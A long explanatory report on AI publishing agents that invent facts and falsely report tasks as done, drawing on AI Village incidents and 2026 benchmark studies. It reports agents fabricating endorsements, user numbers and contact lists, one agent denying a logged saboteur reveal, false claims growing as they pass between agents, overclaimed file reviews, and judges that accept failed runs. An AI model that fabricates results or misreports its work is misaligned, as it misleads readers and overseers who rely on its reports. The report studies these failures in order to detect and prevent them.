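Even so, Opus 4.5 published an article, "The Gullibility Problem", that repeated the claim that it had hallucinated its reply. The article mentioned that an earlier reply had turned up, but treated this as a complication. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 mistook itself for Opus 4.5 and wrote a post in response to Davis. A human reader then explained that the first reply was real, and Opus 4.5 corrected itself in the chat at about noon.

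Each agent could have avoided its mistake with a quick check. Sonnet 4.5 needed to look at which blog the comment was on, Opus 4.5 to open the full post before replying again, and Opus 4.1 to compare its name with the one in the comment. Opus 4.5 had already seen the evidence against its article's claim when it wrote the article.

Another agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, published a mistake about its own history that week. It wrote a post about being new to the Village on 25 November, but AI Digest's timeline shows that it had joined on 22 October. Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November, and Haiku 4.5 seems to have copied Opus 4.5's introduction.

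In a later game, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had a similar exchange. Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was the secret saboteur, and Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything, even after another agent produced the log. According to Kozobarich, Opus 4.5 then apologised for spreading unverified information. In both cases, Opus 4.5 was right at first but backed down after a confident denial.

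### Missing information

Suppose a conference website requires a job title for every speaker, and the author hasn't given the agent one. *GapLeak* (2026) calls this an information gap. A person can often tell that a request is excessive and skip the field or abandon the form, but an agent might not. It might invent a title. It might also find the real one somewhere it had no permission to look, such as the author's private email, and publish it even though the author wanted to keep it private.

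Models differ in how openly they fill such gaps. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with simulated users. GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. For example, a model might plan a trip assuming that the user has a car, without mentioning it. These tasks did not involve publishing, but an unstated assumption on a published page would look like a fact to readers.

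Invented information can also start as a placeholder. When OpenAI's o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password. Tekofsky (2025), in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, suggests that o3 later loses track of which details are invented, because its memory gets shorter over time and the warning that they are placeholders disappears. Tekofsky found this habit only in o3 and gives no count. In another case, agents with empty memories had to build personal websites, and o3 made up a person, Alex Doe, to write about.

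Agents that write research reports have the same problem. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, the AI team at the electronics company Oppo analysed about 1,000 such reports and found that nearly 20% of the errors were plausible but invented content. One report gave an investment fund's return as exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, although such data isn't public.

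### Misread pages

In summer 2025, the agents competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking the wrong buttons. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the model recorded its misclicks in memory as system errors, and so expected the next one to be a system error too. It eventually published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help".

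Gemini 2.5 Pro carried on in this way on Substack. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz (2026) count 17 posts, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". Gemini 2.5 Pro also once reported a chat icon that wasn't on its screen. When it clicked where it thought the icon was, the calculator opened. The mistake became known in the Village as the "chat-to-calculator bug".

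In these complaints, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its failures much as it did in its notes, which gave the wrong cause. It doesn't seem to have invented the complaints to impress anyone. Similarly, an agent writing a company's help pages may publish a warning that a feature is broken because it couldn't find the button.

### How a false belief spreads

An agent can mistake an uncertain belief for settled fact when it reads its own summary in a memory file. A shortened file tends to keep the conclusion and drop the doubts and reasons behind it, as Kozobarich explains.

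The Village has one case where an agent's notes are available from both before and after they were shortened. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a social site were mostly talking to themselves, so it listed the discussions to avoid. Shortening changed this sensible note about wasted time into a warning about the agent's sanity. In the shortened file, Gemini had to avoid the discussions to prevent "context collapse within the simulation" (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*).

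Laboratory tests show that such notes can affect what agents do. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent in a block-building game whose memory file contained a false note that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased the note, the agent built taller towers. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling recognised that the correct answer to a sum was 61 but still gave 122.

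Agents also pick up false beliefs from each other. While organising a live event in 2025, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the other agents read the claim in a shared file and treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents' models came from several companies, so mixing models did not prevent the error from spreading.

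A false claim can also grow as it spreads. In October 2025, the agents built a website that helped people check which benefits they were eligible for, and they emailed charities about it. Heifer International replied to two agents, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and declined both times. The table shows how, according to Tekofsky and Kozobarich, the agents' account of these replies changed.

| Stage | Claim about Heifer |
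|---|---|
| Heifer's two replies | It declined the agents' request |
| Sonnet 4.5's message to the other agents | It had declined but also "validated" the tool |
| Later emails from Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool valuable, and a senior director had tested it |
| Later emails from Opus 4.1 | It had validated the tool and was deploying it globally |
| End of the campaign | Its teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people, which cut screening time by 90% |

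Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and interpreted it correctly. Its memory file, which the harness included in every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim. Having the correct fact in memory did not stop it from publishing Sonnet 4.5's false claim.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tests this effect under more controlled conditions. An agent sees other agents agree on something false, writes a summary of its beliefs, and later answers alone using only that summary. According to Kozobarich, the researchers found that agents adopted false claims as memories.

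### Pressure to show results

The Heifer emails were part of a larger campaign in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained false claims, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

The emails to games journalists promoted a daily puzzle that the agents had built. Tekofsky found that the emails mostly started out accurate but became inaccurate after five to ten messages, with no misunderstood reply to explain the change. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game in class. Sonnet 3.7 added testimonials and user numbers, and in its recorded reasoning it gave only a brief purpose: "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". It had no user numbers, and seems to have made them up because the email called for some.

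This suggests that agents invent results when a task requires success and they have none to report, but nobody reran the campaign without that pressure to see whether the inventions stopped. The goal also didn't affect every agent equally. GPT-5 sent seven emails with invented endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones.

Shah and colleagues tested two research agents that carry out computer science research from the hypothesis to the written paper. NDTV reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and it took considerable detective work to discover this.

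Agents seldom say they intend to make something up. The Village's staff reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, where an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so. These included fake web addresses and reports of actions the agents had never taken. The count leaves out most of the false claims that Tekofsky describes, because the agents made them without saying they would fabricate anything.

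The true number of intentional cases could also be higher. A summary can leave out part of the reasoning, and Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model writes the reasoning that viewers see for the Gemini agents. An author therefore can't rely on an agent's visible reasoning to find out whether the agent has invented something.

### Are newer agents more truthful?

Tekofsky reports that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful and stay on task longer than those from early 2025. For example, o3 regularly claimed to have things that didn't exist, such as a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2 had not done so by February 2026. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also notes the improvement but lists persistent hallucination among the limitations of the Village's agents.

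The improvement was incomplete. Opus 4.5 had been out for three days when it published its mistaken article, and Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were also recent models when they sent the emails about Heifer.

In the Village's 2026 results, Gemini models still made up data casually, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek-V3.2 pressed Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept a made-up performance figure.

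Gemini 2.5 Pro published a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with supposed proof that an intelligent adversary was sabotaging its computer. On 22 June 2026, the staff asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) reports that they talked Gemini out of this belief in nine minutes. Basic network tests also disproved it, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory, but Gemini kept misclicking and now blamed ordinary bugs.

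The Village shows what can happen, but not how often it happens. It runs only one copy of each model, so nobody can tell whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would develop the same beliefs. Agents also influence one another, and there is no comparison group. Much of the detailed evidence is about models from 2025, which are well behind the best models of December 2026.

Some of the Village's own records are unreliable too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries on AI Digest's timeline, which carries a warning that they may be inaccurate. In one, it wrote that the agents' emails to charities received no responses, although Heifer had replied twice. In another, it reported as a discovery that the agents lived in "divergent realities", because they saw different comment counts on the same Substack posts. But agents would also report different counts if they looked at different times or misread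 the page, as Opus 4.5 did.

There is still no good estimate of how many false claims an author should expect per article. In the 2026 tests of other agents, Song and colleagues measured whether models state their assumptions, and the KNOWS benchmark included faithfulness to sources among its checks, but neither counted the invented statements in published posts.

### A safeguard for each cause

A general instruction such as "be accurate" doesn't cover what an agent should do when it lacks a fact. The safeguards in the table are more specific, but each has gaps.

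| Cause | Safeguard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A required field has no source | Allow the agent to leave it blank, ask, or stop | Information the agent doesn't realise is missing |
| The agent forgets that a placeholder is invented | Mark placeholders in a fixed format and block publication while any remain | Invented details without the mark |
| The agent misreads a page | Have it open the item at its own address and look again before it reports a problem | Pages that are themselves wrong or out of date |
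| A false belief comes from memory or another agent | Store a source with each fact and reopen it before publishing | Sources that are themselves false |
| The task calls for good results | Supply approved figures and accept "no results yet" as an answer | Exaggeration that uses no figures |

A placeholder should be obvious to anyone who sees it. "[MISSING: speaker's job title]" is safer than "Senior Analyst", which the agent could mistake for a real title once it has lost its notes. A script can also search the draft for "[MISSING" and block publication if it finds a match. GPT-5.1 recommended a similar format, "BLOCKED(reason)", to the other agents during the blogging goal.

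Developers can also train agents to ask for missing information. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes browser models that Microsoft trained on examples of this behaviour. If the user says only "book me a flight", the agent should ask for each required detail, fill it in, and get permission before it submits the form. The developers discarded training examples in which the agent made up information about the user. However, they didn't let the agent that produced the examples post on real forums, so the training may carry over less well to publishing.

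Instructions alone may not stop an agent from making things up. Song and colleagues found that prompts changed some of the models' habits easily and others hardly at all. An author can test this by giving the agent a harmless draft with one fact missing. If the agent invents a plausible one, it needs a stricter harness or a different model.

Requiring a source for each claim would have helped with the Heifer emails. To support "Heifer validated our tool", the agent would have had to attach Heifer's email, which was a rejection. The source should be the original document, because a memory file or a message from another agent may repeat the error. A program can check that a quoted passage appears in the source, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim.

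An agent can also publish something false because its source is false. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites an investigation in which paid services posted many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice. An agent writing a buying guide could have cited a real page for every claim about the wristband. For important claims, agents should therefore look for a source with no connection to the seller.

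After someone corrects a false claim in a post, the agent could still publish it again, because its memory file and any shared documents may still contain the claim. The author should correct those copies too and record why the claim was wrong, so that the next summary doesn't repeat it.

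## Why do agents report a job as done when it is not?

A false completion is an agent's report that a task is done when it is not. An agent can make one without lying, for example by misreading a page or trusting a tool's success message. Unlike an error message, a false completion gives nobody a reason to check the job, so a missing post can stay missing until a reader asks for it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example from customer service. An airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it.

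### Where false completions come from

Some false reports begin when a tool or website reports success although nothing has changed, or only part of the work has gone through, as in the Hashnode case. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They ran seven websites themselves and gave agents each task twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault added. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished without checking the order. Without the forgery, it completed the same task correctly. Six browser agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with forged responses.

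An agent can also look at a page too early, like the one that acted on the wrong profile after a slow page load. After the agent clicks "Publish", the editor may still show the finished article while the site processes the request. A screenshot taken then looks the same whether the request later succeeds or fails.

In long jobs, agents may stop partway through a list and report all of it as finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, then checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another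 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose large, tedious collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates are too high for short jobs. Checking the links in 40 old posts is similarly tedious.

Agents also mistake an intermediate result for the final one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," although it had uploaded the result to a different branch from the one its colleagues were reviewing. A publishing agent could similarly put a post on a company's test site, check it there and report it as live.

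Finally, an agent can interpret a page correctly and then take the wrong action. The clearest example comes from a small experiment in 2026.

### The agent that logged itself out

One person gave a browser agent four small tasks and ran each 20 times with two models. After every run, a program checked whether the page met a condition that had been set in advance and that the agent never saw. The table shows how often the agent reported success on a task it had failed.

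| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a target number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In total, the agent falsely reported the job as done in 91 of 160 runs. Five other runs reached the step limit without a report. The agent did not report failure in any run.

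The experimenter concluded that reliability depends on the combination of model and task, because each model did worse than the other on at least one task. The evidence for this is weak, because gpt-oss-120b did far better on the deletion task and did worse on the counting task by only two runs, which could easily be chance.

The login task went differently in earlier tests with a third model, Llama-3.3-70B. The agent had to enter a username and password on a practice website, and it succeeded if the page showed a "Logout" link. Llama filled in both fields, clicked "Login" and correctly noted that the "Logout" link indicated a successful login. It then clicked that link and logged itself out. The "Login" link came back, and Llama cited it in its final report as proof that the login had worked.

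This happened in 34 of 89 runs. The rate varied from 10% to 60% between sessions, so a single session would have given a very misleading estimate. It varied even though the code and prompt stayed the same and the model's temperature, which controls randomness, was zero.

Mistral Small encountered the same link in the same position and stopped. Llama went wrong because it didn't treat "I have finished" as a reason to stop. A publishing agent could make the same mistake with an "Unpublish" button that appears only on live posts.

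The experimenter then added three decoy links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first place to fourth. The failure did not occur in any of the next 26 runs. If the true failure rate were 38%, that would be almost impossible. If it were 10%, the rate in the best session, it would happen about 6% of the time (0.9²⁶), so the decoys probably reduced the failures, but this is not certain. They only moved the harmful link away from the position the agent tended to click, and did not teach the agent when to stop.

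In a separate test, the experimenter cleared the cookies and reloaded the page halfway through the login task. Mistral Small detected that the login page had returned and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This suggests that agents are more likely to report a failure that is obvious on the page than one they would have to look for.

The experiment has serious limits, most of which its author points out. The models are small and much less capable than the current leading ones. The same person wrote the software, ran the tests and checked the results, and found five measurement errors while doing so. Two further tasks designed to reproduce Llama's mistake failed to do so in ten runs, so the author withdrew an earlier claim that all browser agents behave this way. The company hosting the Llama model has since withdrawn it. The model's weights are public, so others could still run it elsewhere,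 but a different setup might give different rates.

### Do stronger models admit failure?

Stronger models fail less often, but they seldom report the failures they do have. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, agents did not report the failure in 349 of the 400 flawed attempts.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) found the same in a system built on Qwen3.7-plus, which beat the human reference score on a set of 361 desktop tasks. The system failed 71 of the tasks and claimed success on 64 of those. It never reported a failure, although it had a command for doing so and roughly 9,100 opportunities to use it.

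The system fully solved 80.3% of all tasks, and its claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, so a claim added almost no information beyond the overall success rate. Claims from a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were less reliable but more informative, because they were correct 44.9% of the time while the agent solved only 32.1% of the same tasks.

Models differ considerably in how often they falsely report success. Advani found that GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failed customer-service conversations and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model's reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did best, but it still misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Claude Fable 5 did so in about 75%, and the three GPT-5.6 models in 93.6%. All of these models have had successors,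 but nobody has yet published the same test for the newer models.

People cope better than agents when a website misbehaves. On 140 of the tasks by Yin and colleagues, the added faults lowered people's first-attempt success rate from 76.4% to 66.4%. On the full set of 519, the success rate of the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. When the six browser agents declared a task finished on a faulty site, they had failed 54% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The faults were deliberate, so an author should expect far fewer false reports on a site that works normally.

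### What does training reward?

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and behaviour that earns a high score becomes more likely. Often another AI model, called the judge, gives the score. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), the judge reads the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of the run, then decides whether the task succeeded. The agent also gets credit for using the correct format. Neither part of the score rewards the agent for reporting that it failed.

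Suppose such a judge accepts 20% of failed runs when the agent claims success, and each accepted run earns one point. On a task it cannot do, the agent would earn an average of 0.2 points by claiming success and nothing by admitting failure. Over thousands of tasks, training would favour claiming success.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judge models on 1,019 runs that people had labelled. The judges accepted failed runs much more often than they rejected successful ones, and they relied more on the agent's own account than on what the screen showed. On the hardest cases, the average judge did little better than chance, with 52% accuracy.

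OpenAI has blamed rewards of this kind for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, so their results in the file reviews suggest that it fixed the problem only partly, if at all.

Smyth and colleagues also consider a different explanation. If the training tasks are easy enough, a model always does the work it reports, so training never has to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. The model would report work it hasn't done only later, on a job so tedious that claiming to have finished takes much less effort than finishing. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

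### Does asking for evidence or a second opinion help?

Telling an agent that it hasn't finished often doesn't help, at least with small models. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) gave an agent running Qwen3-VL-30B a check that rejected premature reports of completion and provided feedback. The agent reported the task as done again in 73.4% of these cases.

As an alternative, the researchers generated four more possible next actions whenever the agent tried to stop, and let it stop only if all of them agreed. This raised the success rate of one small model, OpenCUA-7B, from 27.2% to 31.1%. The method has little effect on a model that usually generates the same action each time, so the researchers didn't use it with Qwen3-VL-8B, whose samples agreed 88% of the time.

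It may help to have the agent check whether a task is possible before starting it. In the system that Kumar and colleagues studied, the model did this in a separate step, inspecting the computer without changing anything. At that stage, Qwen3.7-plus refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. The same model never admitted failure once it had started work. A publishing agent could likewise confirm at the start that it has the right login, permission to publish and all the files.

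An agent's behaviour during a run can also show that the run is failing. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that responds to signs such as repeated screens, unusually long output and phrases like "not working". It caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. It missed many of the quick failures that showed few of these signs, which are probably the most common kind in a short publishing job.

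A second model is of limited use for catching false reports if it only reads the record of the run. Advani asked five models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to tell false claims of success from true ones. The best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the models gave credit for confident closing messages.

Checkers do better when they treat the agent's report as a claim to test. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and gives them precedence over anything the agent says. It wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while one older checker accepted at least 22% and another at least 45%.

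Sometimes screenshots don't show whether a task succeeded. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent had to switch on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The screenshots were inconclusive, so the checker opened the menu itself, queried the system settings and found that the task had failed.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a general version of this approach. Its checker uses the record of the run, the current screen and stored data, such as files and databases. It can mark a requirement as met, unmet or unknown, but it never marks one as met on the agent's statement alone. The table shows how many failed runs each kind of checker wrongly accepted.

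| Test | Model that judges what it is shown | Automatically written test program | Checker that gathers its own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone tasks | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Desktop tasks | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

The new checker rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. It reached no verdict in 18% to 30% of runs, which a person would have to review. It also needs access to the stored data, which an author has on their own WordPress site but not on LinkedIn or Substack.

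Another approach is to make the agent supply the evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called SmartSnap that trains agents to finish the task and capture images proving it, so the judge has less to look through. The evidence still has to match the claim. A screenshot of a post in the agent's logged-in browser shows that the post exists, but not whether anyone else can read it.

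### What does "published" mean?

An agent may call a post published when the site has only saved, queued or hidden it. The table lists the usual cases and how to confirm whether the post is public in each. "Logged out" means using a private browser window or another browser that is not signed in to the author's account.

| Actual state | Why it looks published | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved as a draft | The editor shows the full text and "Saved" | The site's list of posts says "Draft", and the public address doesn't show the post when logged out |
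| Scheduled | The site confirms the post and gives it an address | The list shows a future date; the post appears when logged out after that time |
| Held for moderation | The author can see the post in its place on the page | The post is missing when logged out, or from a second ordinary account if the forum is for members only |
| Visible only to the author or staff | The page opens normally at its final address | The same address fails when logged out |
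| Live, but in an old version | The page is public and has the right title | A sentence that exists only in the new version is missing when logged out |
| Live on a test site | The page is public and the text is correct | The domain in the address isn't the intended one |

The agent should open the post's final address for this check. Many systems also create preview links, some of which work for anyone who has them, so a preview can load in a logged-out browser while the post is still a draft. The agent also has to look for the post's text on the page, because some sites return a success code with an error message when a page is missing.

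Moderation is the easiest case to miss. Some sites label a held comment as awaiting approval, but others show it to its author as if it were published, so checking from the author's account won't reveal the hold. The usual problem with scheduled posts is the time zone. A post set for 9:00 may go out at 9:00 in the site's time zone, hours before or after the author expected.

None of these observations covers email. To confirm that a newsletter went out, the author has to see it arrive at a subscribed test address.

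A post may also be live but missing from the logged-out view, because many sites serve visitors a stored copy of a page that can be minutes old. An agent that then publishes again creates a duplicate, like the second reply to a reader in the AI Village. If the list of posts shows the post as "Published", the agent should wait and reload the public page.

The author can prevent much of the confusion by banning the word "published" from the agent's report. Instead, the agent would report the post's status in the list of posts, its public address, the time it checked that address while logged out, and the first and last sentences it saw there. The author should also let the agent answer "could not confirm" so that it doesn't have to claim success.

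## How can the reliability of a publishing agent be measured?

Agents often report flawed work as finished, so a reliability test needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. A tester can inspect the site afterwards, log what happens during the run, capture what the agent tries to submit, or have a person or an AI model review a recording. Each method misses some errors, and the tests contain mistakes too. The tester also needs to repeat the test enough times to tell whether the agent is reliable or succeeded by chance.

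### Inspecting the result

A final-state check inspects what the site or file contains after the agent finishes, for example by reading back a published post. It doesn't matter whether the agent typed the post, pasted it or used a script.

A program that grades an agent's work checks only what its developers thought of. OSWorld, a widely used set of 361 desktop tasks, includes a request to zoom out "a little bit" in a spreadsheet whose cells are too big. Epoch AI found that the program checks only whether the zoom level has gone down. An agent could zoom out from 260% to an impractical 10% and still pass.

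A program that checks only the new post would pass an agent that also deleted an old one. To catch such side effects, the program has to copy the whole site's contents before the run and compare the copy with the site afterwards. Even then, it can miss a change that the agent reversed. If the agent publishes a draft by mistake and withdraws it a minute later, the site looks unchanged, but subscribers may already have received the draft by email.

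*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds the check of an agent's work into its test websites. In some tasks, the site calculates a code from what the agent has done, and the agent passes if it reports the right code. Content creation and publishing was one of seven kinds of task, and the easiest on average. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on it, at 80.9%, while the 14 model configurations averaged 57.2%. AI agents generated the websites as self-contained pages, with pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. These pages are simpler than a real publishing system, and most of the models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would do on WordPress.

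### Logging the steps

An event check compares a log of what happened during the run with a list of required events. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, built six mock websites that write such a log, including a shop, a hotel search and a document store. Each event has a name and details, such as the item and quantity that the agent put in a shopping basket. For a blog, the required events might look like this invented example:

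```
draft_saved    post = 214
published      post = 214, email = off
```

The agent passes only if the log contains every required event with the right details. One of the real tasks, buying a train ticket, has seven conditions. An agent that picks the wrong fare meets the other six but still fails. The benchmark has 152 tasks with an average of 3.4 conditions each. No AI model takes part in the grading.

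The researchers also recorded whether each agent reported that it had finished. The table shows how much this depended on the harness.

| Model and harness | Reported as done | Confirmed by the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% |

In the last row, the agent completed 87 tasks but did not report 18 of them as done. This error can also cause trouble, because an author who believes a post has failed may publish it again. Each combination ran the tasks only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

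Event checks can catch a mistake that the agent later reversed, but only if the tester has written a condition forbidding it. As described, the WebPageBench conditions mostly list what must happen, so an agent could meet them all and also do something nobody asked for. They also don't check the order of events. If one condition required the agent to untick the email box and another required it to publish, an agent that published before unticking the box would meet both. The invented example avoids this by recording the email setting as part of the publishing event.

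This method works only if the site produces the log. An author can add logging to their own WordPress site but not to Substack or LinkedIn.

### Blocking the last request

Testing an agent on someone else's live site risks sending real orders, messages or posts. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by blocking the final request. For each of 153 tasks on 144 websites, a person first completed the task and identified the request that finalizes it, such as the one that places an order. When an agent attempts the task, the test software lets other traffic through but captures that request before it reaches the site, so the tester can see what the agent would have submitted. When people did the tasks, the software blocked every final request without blocking any ordinary page loads.

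Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at the launch in April 2026, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sonnet completed 6 of the 8 social tasks but only 1 of the 10 in the "Rating" category. In a review of 26 of Sonnet's failures, the agent stopped just before the final submission in 7. Barriers against bots played a part in 8, so the low scores partly reflect how well websites keep out automated visitors.

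In June, NAIL Group, which built ClawBench, still listed 33.3% as the top score. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard also covers a newer set of 130 tasks, which had a single entry in May. That agent sent a final request with the right form in 48.5% of tasks, but with the right content in only 18.5%. All of these models are well behind the best ones of December 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

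Blocking the final request prevents testers from learning whether the site would have accepted the post, held it for moderation or dropped an image. The method also works poorly with some editors that save automatically. They may send the article in earlier requests, so the final one might contain little more than an instruction to publish.

A ClawBench run can also pass without reaching the final request if the agent completes all the earlier steps and then meets an obstacle that the rules allow for. The eight models passed 215 runs in total, but the software blocked a final request in only 111 runs. At least 104 passes therefore depended on the judge's reading of the recording.

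### How far can an AI judge be trusted?

ClawBench uses an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether an agent succeeded. The judge receives the task, a recording of a person doing it and a recording of the agent's run. AI judges can grade thousands of runs, including work that fixed rules can't assess, but they make mistakes. In one run, the judge noted that the agent had invented a phone number but still passed the run.

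Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with people on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The figure for GPT-5.4 is much worse than it looks, because the judge and people never passed the same run. Of the 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and people passed a different 13. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people 91.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For GPT-5.4's runs, these figures give a kappa slightly below 0.

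Yuan and colleagues cite *BrowserArena* (2025) as finding that GPT-4o agreed with people on only 68% of runs. In *BrowserArena*, people chose the better of two agents or called a tie, which probably leaves more room for disagreement than judging whether a single run succeeded.

The judges in several 2026 studies did better. In *ANCHOR* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. The judge built by Rosset and colleagues agreed with people on 81% of runs in one set and 88% in another. It seldom accepted a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the runs that people considered successful, so it would tend to score agents too low.

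*CUA-Universe* (September 2026) reports the best agreement between a judge and human graders, at 97.0% with a kappa of 0.94. Three people graded 960 runs without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 runs the judge had accepted, they found 475 fully successful and the other five partly successful. Of the 480 it had rejected, they found 25 fully successful. The test covered the 16 applications in the benchmark that the judge grades, so the judge might do worse on a blog editor.

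Human graders also make mistakes. When Rosset and colleagues showed them the judge's reasoning, the graders changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, because the judge had found an error that the graders had missed.

### Errors in the tests

Benchmarks sometimes wrongly score a run as a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the check rejected its solution. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, such as one that required a battery percentage from a virtual computer with no battery.

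Checks often reject good work because they accept only particular answers. *Agentic Reward Modeling* describes an agent that saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg". The check rejected it because it accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and two other names. A publishing test could likewise reject a correct upload if WordPress renames the file because its name is already in use.

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and found serious errors in about 10%. Some of these errors remained after a large round of corrections. XLANG Lab reports fixing more than 300 problems for OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version, which its *OSWorld* dates to 28 July 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a later version, after the developers had changed about another 10% of the instructions.

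The audit by Dong and colleagues suggests that OSWorld-Verified still had problems. Of the 57 failures they reviewed, 8 were valid solutions wrongly marked as failures and 2 came from broken tasks. OSWorld 2.0, released on 26 June 2026, is a separate, harder set of tasks, so it doesn't fix the old ones.

Such errors matter more as agents improve. If an agent fails half of its tasks, it probably caused most of the failures itself. Once agents score above 90%, as one now does on OSWorld-Verified, a difference of a few points between two agents may come from faulty checks. Correcting a task can also raise an agent's score, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

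Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their audit doesn't show how often a benchmark passes bad work, which is usually the more dangerous error for an author.

### Does the agent succeed every time?

Many benchmarks report the average success rate for a single attempt, but an author who publishes every week needs to know whether the agent will keep succeeding. *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability.

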